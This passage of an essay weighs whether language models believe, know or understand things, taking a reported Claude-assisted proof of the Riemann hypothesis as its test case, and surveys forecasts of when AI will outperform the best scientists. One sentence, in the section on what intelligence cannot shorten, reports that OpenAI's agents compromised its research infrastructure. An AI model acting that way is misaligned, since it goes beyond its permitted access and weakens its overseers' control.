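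Fierro and colleagues tried this on a small scale with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. On the strictest of their definitions, a system believes something only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it, so Llama 3 didn't know that platypuses are mammals. Plenty of zoology students would have given the same answers. The definition would also be too strict for mathematics, since anyone who believed the axioms would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including the ones nobody has proved yet. A reasonable standard would require a good deal of coherence but not perfection.

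*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether assuming that a model has a single underlying set of beliefs makes its various outputs predictable. It reports that this doesn't work very well for early language models but does for highly capable ones. The paper also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a leading argument for that denial. When someone asks a New Yorker called Sita about Jackson Heights and New York University, she connects the words with a neighbourhood and a university and answers from her beliefs about them. A language model learned to predict tokens. The paper argues that if the model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to go together, and if it has any intentions, they are to predict the next token. It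 might then be an expert on the word "Queens" but have no beliefs about the borough.

This argument confuses what training rewards with what the model learns as a result. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained a small network only to predict moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They found that its internal activity nevertheless recorded which squares held which pieces, and when they altered that record, its predictions changed to match the altered board. Frank Ramsey called a belief a map "by which we steer", and the network's record of the board fits that description well. Later training by reward weakens the argument further, because a model rewarded for valid proofs is no longer learning only to match text.

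*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) concludes that the usual arguments against attributing minds to language models assume what they set out to prove. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about language and cognition, so further experiments may not end them. The best current models very probably have beliefs, if a belief is a fairly stable internal state that guides what a system says and does. Nobody knows whether they have beliefs if a belief must also be conscious, and Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument.

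Opinion may be moving in their direction. Fierro and colleagues' 2024 survey covered 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11 percent thought that language models actually knew things, and 24 percent thought that they could in principle. Among the computer scientists, the figures were 34 and 55 percent. The models of that year were much weaker than today's.

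### Knowledge without reflection, experience or a knower

Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. A dog that reliably finds its way home has animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires a well-founded view of one's own reliability, like that of a navigator who knows her compass is sound and her charts are up to date. A language model could have a great deal of animal knowledge and still be a poor scientist if its confidence didn't fall on unfamiliar questions. Researchers can measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 claims, about 80 of them should be true.

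Some knowledge may require a particular experience. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can't learn what it tastes like from other people's descriptions. A language model may lack all knowledge of this kind, whereas a dog presumably has plenty. This lack would limit the claim that a machine was the best knower of everything. It would matter much less in science, since a chemist can identify the compounds that make durian smell without ever smelling the fruit.

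Karl Popper went further and argued that knowledge doesn't need a knower. In a 1967 lecture, *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, he separated what people think from the content of their theories, problems and arguments, which exists in books and journals whether or not anyone is thinking about it. He asked his audience to imagine that all machines and all memory of how to use them had disappeared. If the libraries survived, he said, people could rebuild their civilization after much suffering, but without the libraries it would take thousands of years. He also described a computer that prints a table of logarithms so long that nobody ever reads most of it, and he counted every figure in the table as objective knowledge.

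If Popper was right, machines could, without knowing anything, add more to knowledge than all human scientists put together. His view of what science accumulates is coherent, but it doesn't settle who the best knower is. He deliberately shifted the subject away from knowers because he thought philosophers paid them too much attention.

### What understanding adds

Someone can know that a theory is true without understanding it. In 2005, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test for the difference. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as small particles in motion can see without arithmetic that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles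 hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put numbers into the gas law will get the right pressure without understanding why it rises.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, use this criterion to distinguish three roles for AI.

| Role | What the machine does | Who understands |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument, or "computational microscope" | Shows what experiments can't, such as how the sugars on the coronavirus's spike protein behave as it opens and closes | People, who work out the general lesson |
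| Source of ideas | Produces a surprising result, such as a form of ammonia under high pressure with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ | People, who in this case saw that the ammonia had spontaneously ionized |
| Agent of understanding | Grasps a new principle and applies it elsewhere | The machine, which can then teach people |

They surveyed dozens of scientists and found no example of the third role. They counted AlphaFold as an oracle, because accurate predictions of protein shapes don't by themselves give anyone a principle to use elsewhere.

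Krenn's own work shows how a machine's results can become easier to understand. His early programs designed quantum experiments that took people weeks to understand. Inspired by de Regt, he and his colleagues built Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph and removes every part it doesn't need. When Theseus solved a problem about producing entangled particles, they immediately saw why the solution worked and extended it to more complicated cases. Theseus didn't have to understand the solution for them to do this.

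It is harder to say when a machine would itself understand something. Krenn and Champion admit that the phrase "without performing exact calculations" is difficult to apply to AI algorithms. Everything a neural network does is calculation. One could instead ask whether a system can predict the direction of an effect without simulating it, which is closer to what the physicist does with the gas.

Krenn and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2022. A human or a machine teaches a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. Language models could probably pass this test for many textbook theories by now, because their training text is full of good explanations of those theories. The test is therefore informative only for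 a theory that no one has explained before.

The test also assumes that whatever a machine understands, it can teach. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues believed that this should always be possible. By 2026, after Krenn's group had spent half a year failing to make sense of its own gravitational-wave detectors, Krenn and Champion were less sure that people would ever fully understand what a superhuman system does. They suggest building an AI teacher that could set exercises, draw diagrams and answer questions about other machines' discoveries. If some discoveries have no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, even the best teacher would fail to explain them, but that wouldn't show that the machine lacked understanding.

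Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding* announces a benchmark proposed by de Regt, Kristian González Barman and two colleagues. People and machines would answer the same questions. Some would require only information, some an explanation, and some a judgement about what would happen if circumstances were different, which is the hardest kind to answer from memory.

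In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) thinks that no current or near-future algorithm could understand in his sense, however well it answered such questions. He identifies this kind of understanding with skills, which differ from mere abilities because one learns them for a particular task and has some cognitive control over when to use them. In his view, an AI system can only increase the skills of the people who use it. The requirement of control gives some reason to deny understanding to a program like AlphaFold, which does the same thing with every input, but less reason to deny it to an agent that tries a method, decides that it isn't working and chooses another.

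### Curiosity and creativity

Krenn and Champion also ask whether engineers could reproduce what makes scientists want to understand things. AI researchers already use a simple form of curiosity, rewarding an agent for actions whose consequences it can't yet predict. Such agents learn to play many computer games without being given the score. But they can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because they can never predict the next picture.

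Two measures of surprise that Krenn and Champion describe help explain the mistake. Shannon's surprisal is high when an observation was unlikely. Bayesian surprise is high when an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Each new picture of static is extremely unlikely but changes no beliefs, so an agent that sought Bayesian surprise would soon stop watching. Krenn and Champion doubt that either measure captures the emotion that scientists feel, which often includes a sense of beauty.

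Their example of artificial creativity is Chef Watson, a 2013 IBM project that scored possible recipes for novelty and usefulness. It measured novelty by how much a recipe would change the overall pattern of known recipes, and usefulness by predicting how pleasant the recipe would taste. Professional chefs judged many of the results both new and good. Science has no equivalent of the taste predictions. Krenn's group has had over 100 research leaders rate more than 4,000 AI-generated research ideas, but still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

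On Zagzebski's account of knowledge, a machine would need something like curiosity to be a knower, because a knower must care about the truth. The other accounts allow a machine without curiosity to know a great deal if someone else asks it good questions.

### Who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true

The proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is a good test of all these views, because several independent programs checked it before any person understood it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet.

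| Account of knowledge | Alpöge and other mathematicians | Claude | The proof checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Yes, because the checks are a good reason | If it has beliefs | No, they have no beliefs |
| Reliable process | Yes | If it has beliefs | No, though they are very reliable |
| Success through ability | Yes, though much of the ability isn't theirs | If it has beliefs, and with the checker's help | No |
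| Basic state of mind | Yes | If it has states of mind | No |
| Popper's objective knowledge | Needs no knower; the files contain it | | |

Mathematicians who have followed the checks therefore know that the hypothesis is true, on any of the four accounts of knowers. Alpöge knows far more than they do about the strategy of the proof, but he hasn't mastered all of its mathematics, and for the parts he hasn't mastered he relies on the same programs as everyone else.

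The numbers Claude learned in training normally stay fixed while it works, so a fresh copy started the next morning without the notes would probably have described the hypothesis as still open. If anything on the machine side knew the theorem, it was the model together with its notes and files, and only while they were working together. A person with severe amnesia and a good notebook would be in a similar position.

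Mathematicians had a version of this argument fifty years ago. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out in 1979 that no mathematician had surveyed the whole proof, which had always been possible with earlier proofs. He accepted the theorem but concluded that mathematicians knew it partly by experiment, because their evidence included the reliability of a machine.

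Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon proves so many important theorems that the other Martians come to trust him completely. Eventually he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to follow, and they accept these too, with the words "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was the same kind of appeal to authority and differed only in how good our reasons are for trusting the authority.

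The Riemann proof is better than the original four-colour proof in this respect, because Appel and Haken wrote their programs for that one problem, whereas the independent checkers that accepted the Riemann proof work on any proof in Lean. ENTER.CO reports that someone also rebuilt the exported proof on an isolated computer and got the same 61.5-billion-byte file. But people understand less of the Riemann proof. Appel and Haken knew why their list of cases was enough, and they used the computer only for the tedious part. Claude contributed some of the central ideas, so it is closer to Simon, although Simon's work never had to pass a checker.

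The philosopher Tyler Burge denied that using a computer makes mathematics an experimental science. Anyone working through a long proof by hand relies on memory and notes, which can also fail, and we don't usually call the result empirical. Burge is probably right that the two methods differ only in degree. That makes the four-colour theorem and the Riemann hypothesis less unusual as knowledge, but no easier to understand.

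John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the fact that scientists constantly rely on evidence they have never seen. He cites a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or even fully checked it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something by having good reason to trust others who have the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows it. Either description seems acceptable for the physicists, because every part of the evidence was in the mind of at least one of them.

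The Riemann proof does not meet that condition, since some parts of it may not be in any human mind. The mathematical community can still know the theorem by trusting the checkers. Hardwig emphasized that scientists must trust each other's honesty as well as competence. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but his honesty hardly matters here because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. People must still trust those who wrote the checkers, or the colleagues who vouch for them.

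Mathematicians also hoped to gain more from a proof than the knowledge that the hypothesis is true. They can now rely on the many results that others proved by assuming it, but a certificate from Lean can't serve as a dictionary between branches of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof that was both correct and understood would complete such a dictionary, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

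A fairly simple test can show whether a person or a machine understands the proof. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares an important symmetry with the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to their function. Someone who understood the proof should be able to say where it fails and why, without running 17 million lines of code. If Claude can do that, and can also say how far the method extends to functions that nobody has tried, it meets de Regt's criterion at least as well as Alpöge does.

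Understanding can also come after a proof. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his theorems, because hardly anyone else knew the field well enough to judge it. They had confirmed it after half a year, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Scholze later said that he hadn't understood why his argument worked when he asked for the check, and that the formalization had helped him to see it. Michael Rubinstein has already published a draft that explains some of the methods in the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

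### Science that no human understands

In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham said it would be very discouraging to ask a computer whether the Riemann hypothesis was true and learn that it was, but that nobody would be able to understand the proof. People disagree about whether such a result would be a failure of science or only a disappointment.

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that understanding was a psychological by-product of science and not a subject for the philosophy of science. The best argument for his view comes from medicine. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Nobody would have wanted patients to wait for the explanation. If a machine found a cure for Alzheimer's disease that no one could explain, and trials showed that it was safe and effective, it would be very strange to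 say that medical science had failed. Physics hasn't failed just because most people don't understand general relativity. Perhaps it would be enough for machines to understand the science of the future.

On the other side, the physicist Iulia Georgescu insists that discovery isn't the same as understanding. She writes in *Science Needs Scientists* that she was once enthusiastic about AI in research but has changed her mind about what it is good for. The best practical argument for her position is that people who understand a result can predict when it will stop holding. If engineers built one of Krenn's detectors without understanding its design and found it noisier than calculated, they would not know which part they could safely change. Krenn and Champion expect people to keep choosing the direction of research and how to fund it, and they ask whether people could safely validate discoveries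 they don't understand.

A good enough AI teacher would weaken this practical argument, because people could ask it which part of the detector to change, though they would still have to trust its answer. But many scientists also want to understand the world for its own sake, and a machine can't do that for them, just as nobody can enjoy music on someone else's behalf. Krenn and Champion recall a story by Ted Chiang in which human scientists can no longer make discoveries and spend their careers interpreting the work of superior minds. Some give up, but others carry on, as mathematicians now seem to be doing. Once the checkers had accepted the Riemann proof, mathematicians had little reason to doubt the theorem, but they immediately began trying to explain it.

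## When AI might outperform the best scientists, on each account

Most forecasters ask when AI will be able to do particular things, and few ask when it will understand science. By late 2026, their dates ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Much of that spread is because they are forecasting different things.

### Dates from the people building AI

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It could direct experiments and work alone for weeks, and millions of copies could run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later.

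AI now fits parts of Amodei's description. It has proved theorems that no one had been able to prove, and agents work unattended for days. But AI agents failed all 135 attempts at the follow-up studies that scientists set them in *Into the Unknown*, and a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields would be unlikely to do that. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his definition unchanged and wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or "considerably further out". If no such system exists by early 2028, the shorter estimate will have been wrong, but the longer one has no date to check it against.

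OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher", but descriptions of the target vary. When OpenAI announced it in October 2025, The Information reported that the company meant a system that could do more advanced research than an intern. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described a system that handles entire research projects. Fortune (2026) described one that could set its own research questions, which is a much higher standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions only a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and on aligning AI with human intentions.

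In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But high-level planning made up very little of their output, and humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI could hit its target with a system that is excellent at improving AI but has never had to choose a research question in a field such as medicine.

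According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within five to ten years in December 2025. By May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October he expected it in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. He hasn't made his definition easier to meet. It covers every human cognitive ability, and in January, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he also wanted AI to both solve existing conjectures and make groundbreaking ones. His forecast therefore seems to have changed because he sees the evidence differently. But in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved, and he has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

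Hassabis did change his example of the goal. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he now asks whether an AI with only the knowledge of 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. His earlier test was whether an AI could discover general relativity, which far fewer physicists were close to finding than the 1905 results. A system might therefore pass much of the new test without being as exceptional as Einstein.

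*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) proposes a much later target of 2050 for AI scientists that make major discoveries autonomously and win a Nobel Prize. They would have to produce discoveries at scale, choose topics strategically and explain why the results matter. The prize is symbolic, and Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the prize committee had to worry about whether a candidate was human.

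Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse expects AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 "at the latest", according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* In the same article, Ross King, an organizer of the Nobel Turing Challenge, said the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. Nobel committees often wait twenty years or more to reward a discovery, so a machine that made one in 2030 might not win until 2050.

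### Dates from surveys

A panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AGI much later than the companies do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records, gave a median of 2047.

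The panel's AGI would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. One difficult profession would be enough to delay it, so AI could surpass every living physicist years before the panel's date if it still fell short in diplomacy, for example. It could also meet the definition without matching the best physicists, who are far above the 90th percentile. The panel's dates may also be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

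Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, published in September 2026 by the research group AI Impacts. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. A machine that could do every task could do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. The survey's organizers don't know why it is 56 years later. Perhaps "every task" sounds abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as plumbing. Only about 10 percent of the people invited replied, and their answers date from December 2024, well before AI's recent results in mathematics.

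People can disagree even when they share a definition. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent thought it already existed, while 52.4 percent thought that reaching it required a fundamental discovery. The sample is too small to represent the field, but researchers who disagree this much about the present seem unlikely to agree about 2030.

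| Forecast or target | Date | Must AI choose its own problems? | Must it do physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's powerful AI | 2027 or early 2028, possibly much later | No, people can assign them | Only by directing people or machines |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Descriptions differ | No |
| Hassabis's AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Yes | Not necessarily |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | Yes | Yes |
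| Kitano's AI scientist | 2050 | Yes | Yes, with automated laboratories |
| The expert panel's AGI | 2050 | Where the job involves it | No |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | Yes | Yes |

None of these forecasters seems to have published a new date since Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published that month. According to the update's title, the "intelligence explosion" now looks likely in 2027 "after all". An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement of AI by AI, so this forecast is closer to OpenAI's target than to Kitano's. FutureSearch, which tracks such forecasts, reports that the group's Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had already moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. It admits that fitting all the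 forecasts to one definition is sometimes a stretch.

### What intelligence cannot shorten

However intelligent an AI system is, it has to wait for cells to grow. Amodei describes such limits using the economic idea of marginal returns, which here means the gain from a bit more intelligence. A laboratory short of data may gain little from extra intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from extra pilots. Five things can limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

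Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of thinking and eight years of experiments that must be done one after another. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would still need just over eight years. Noahpinion predicts that AI will shorten the time between experiment and theory by a factor of ten or more, but that would have saved less than a year in one of its own examples, the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in only about a year once the necessary data existed. Running more copies of the AI wouldn't finish the ten-year project sooner either, though it would allow many other projects to run at the same time.

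Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. Powerful AI might make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in the field into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

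He acknowledges that these are guesses. He expects high returns because the same few people tend to make the big discoveries, and because many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. But early success also brings money and talented students, which make further success more likely, and most discoveries look overdue in hindsight.

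Chollet, quoted by Noahpinion, suggests that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound, so that improving it eventually resembles making an already round ball rounder. The bound follows from his definition, since no learner can get more information out of an observation than it contains. He doesn't think individual people have reached it. If they are fairly close, which nobody has measured, AI's advantage over the best scientists would come mostly from speed, memory and numbers.

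Better drugs could shorten clinical trials. Amodei attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work, because showing a small benefit takes a very large trial. A drug that works twice as well needs roughly a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. But researchers testing a drug against ageing have to wait for people to age, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, and Exame notes that the company's drug candidates still have to prove safe and effective in patients.

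In some parts of physics, the necessary data may not exist for decades. A physicist writing for Science 2.0 points out that if AI produced a better theory of quantum gravity, somebody would still have to build the instrument to test it. Nobody would build it if the only test needed an accelerator as wide as the Earth's orbit. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports Hassabis's prediction that AGI could transform physics first. The difficulty of getting data is a good reason to doubt that prediction.

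Shortages can slow AI research too. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Such short pauses may not delay research much. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model further in August, other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed.

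AI and human scientists both have to wait for cells to grow, trials to finish and telescopes to collect data, so these waits will delay cures more than they delay AI becoming the better scientist. They still affect the comparison, because an AI gets less practice in fields where each result takes years, and it could be better than people long before the results prove it.

### How the date depends on the account of intelligence

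When AI might outperform the best scientists depends on a different obstacle under each account of intelligence. The probabilities in the table are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

| What intelligence is | What the date mainly depends on | Invented chance that AI leads by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| General problem-solving power | Whether progress in mathematics and programming extends to other sciences | 0.8 |
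| Learning efficiently from little | Whether AI can keep learning from a few observations of something new | 0.6 |
| Accumulated and shared knowledge | How quickly AI can add tested results to what it has read | 0.5 |
| The making of new explanations | Whether AI can find its own problems and the principles that solve them | 0.2 |
| Bodily, tacit and social skill | Robots, and a place for AI in scientists' conversations | 0.1 |

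Someone who finds the five accounts equally plausible gives each a weight of 0.2, multiplies each chance by its weight and adds the results. The overall chance is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.44.

Now suppose this person reads more philosophy, decides that bodily and social skill has nothing to do with intelligence, and moves its weight to general problem-solving power. The overall chance that AI will lead by 2032 rises to 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.58, from less likely than not to more likely than not, although nothing about AI has changed. With the original weights, evidence about new explanations alone would have to raise the chance on that account from 0.2 to 0.9 to produce the same rise.

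The same arithmetic helps explain why spectacular results may not persuade sceptics. If the Riemann proof raised the chance under general problem-solving power from 0.8 to 0.95 and changed nothing else, the overall chance would rise by only 0.03. A modest discovery could raise it more if AI had found the problem itself, because the chance under new explanations has much more room to rise.

The calculation treats the accounts as exclusive, but they aren't. A good scientist plausibly needs some of everything in the table. If AI had to meet all five conditions to lead, its chance of leading would be at most 0.1, the lowest of the five probabilities. The chance would be at least 0.8, the highest of the five, if meeting any one condition were enough. How the accounts combine can therefore matter more than how much weight each one gets.

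Averaging the dates also makes sense only if the accounts are rival claims about what it takes to do the best science. If they are merely different meanings of the word "intelligence", their dates are for different events, and it would be better to give a separate date for each meaning.

### Whether the definitions matter

A practical person might say that if AI finds better drugs and theories than people do, it is the better scientist, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

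Checking a forecast doesn't require a theory of intelligence when the task is fixed and the measure is agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. The experts expected the best system at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

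Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally good at predicting AI's results in 2025. This supports the practical person, because the groups' larger disagreement made little difference to these forecasts. But it also means that a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about human-level AI. Epoch AI notes that better benchmark results may or may not lead to large effects on society. Some of that uncertainty is about economics, such as how fast companies adopt new tools, and philosophy won't reduce it. The rest is about whether success on the measured tasks will carry over to others.

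Even someone who cares only about performance has to choose which performance to measure. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, Scientific American reported in October 2025. The agents completed specific research tasks about 70 percent of the time, but completed a whole project, from the idea to the full report, only 1 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible, since a project with 13 independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Those agents are now old, but the choice of measure remains. Someone who thinks science is problem-solving might reasonably track the separate tasks, while someone who thinks it depends on deciding what to do next would track whole projects.

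The accounts matter most for tasks that nobody has measured yet. Suppose that in 2029 an AI system outperforms the best chemists on 500 research problems. If it did so through a general ability, it should also do well on new kinds of problems. If it relied on a huge store of related examples, it might do badly on problems unlike them. Later tests could show which explanation was right, but a university deciding in 2027 how many chemists to train for careers lasting into the 2060s can't wait for those tests.
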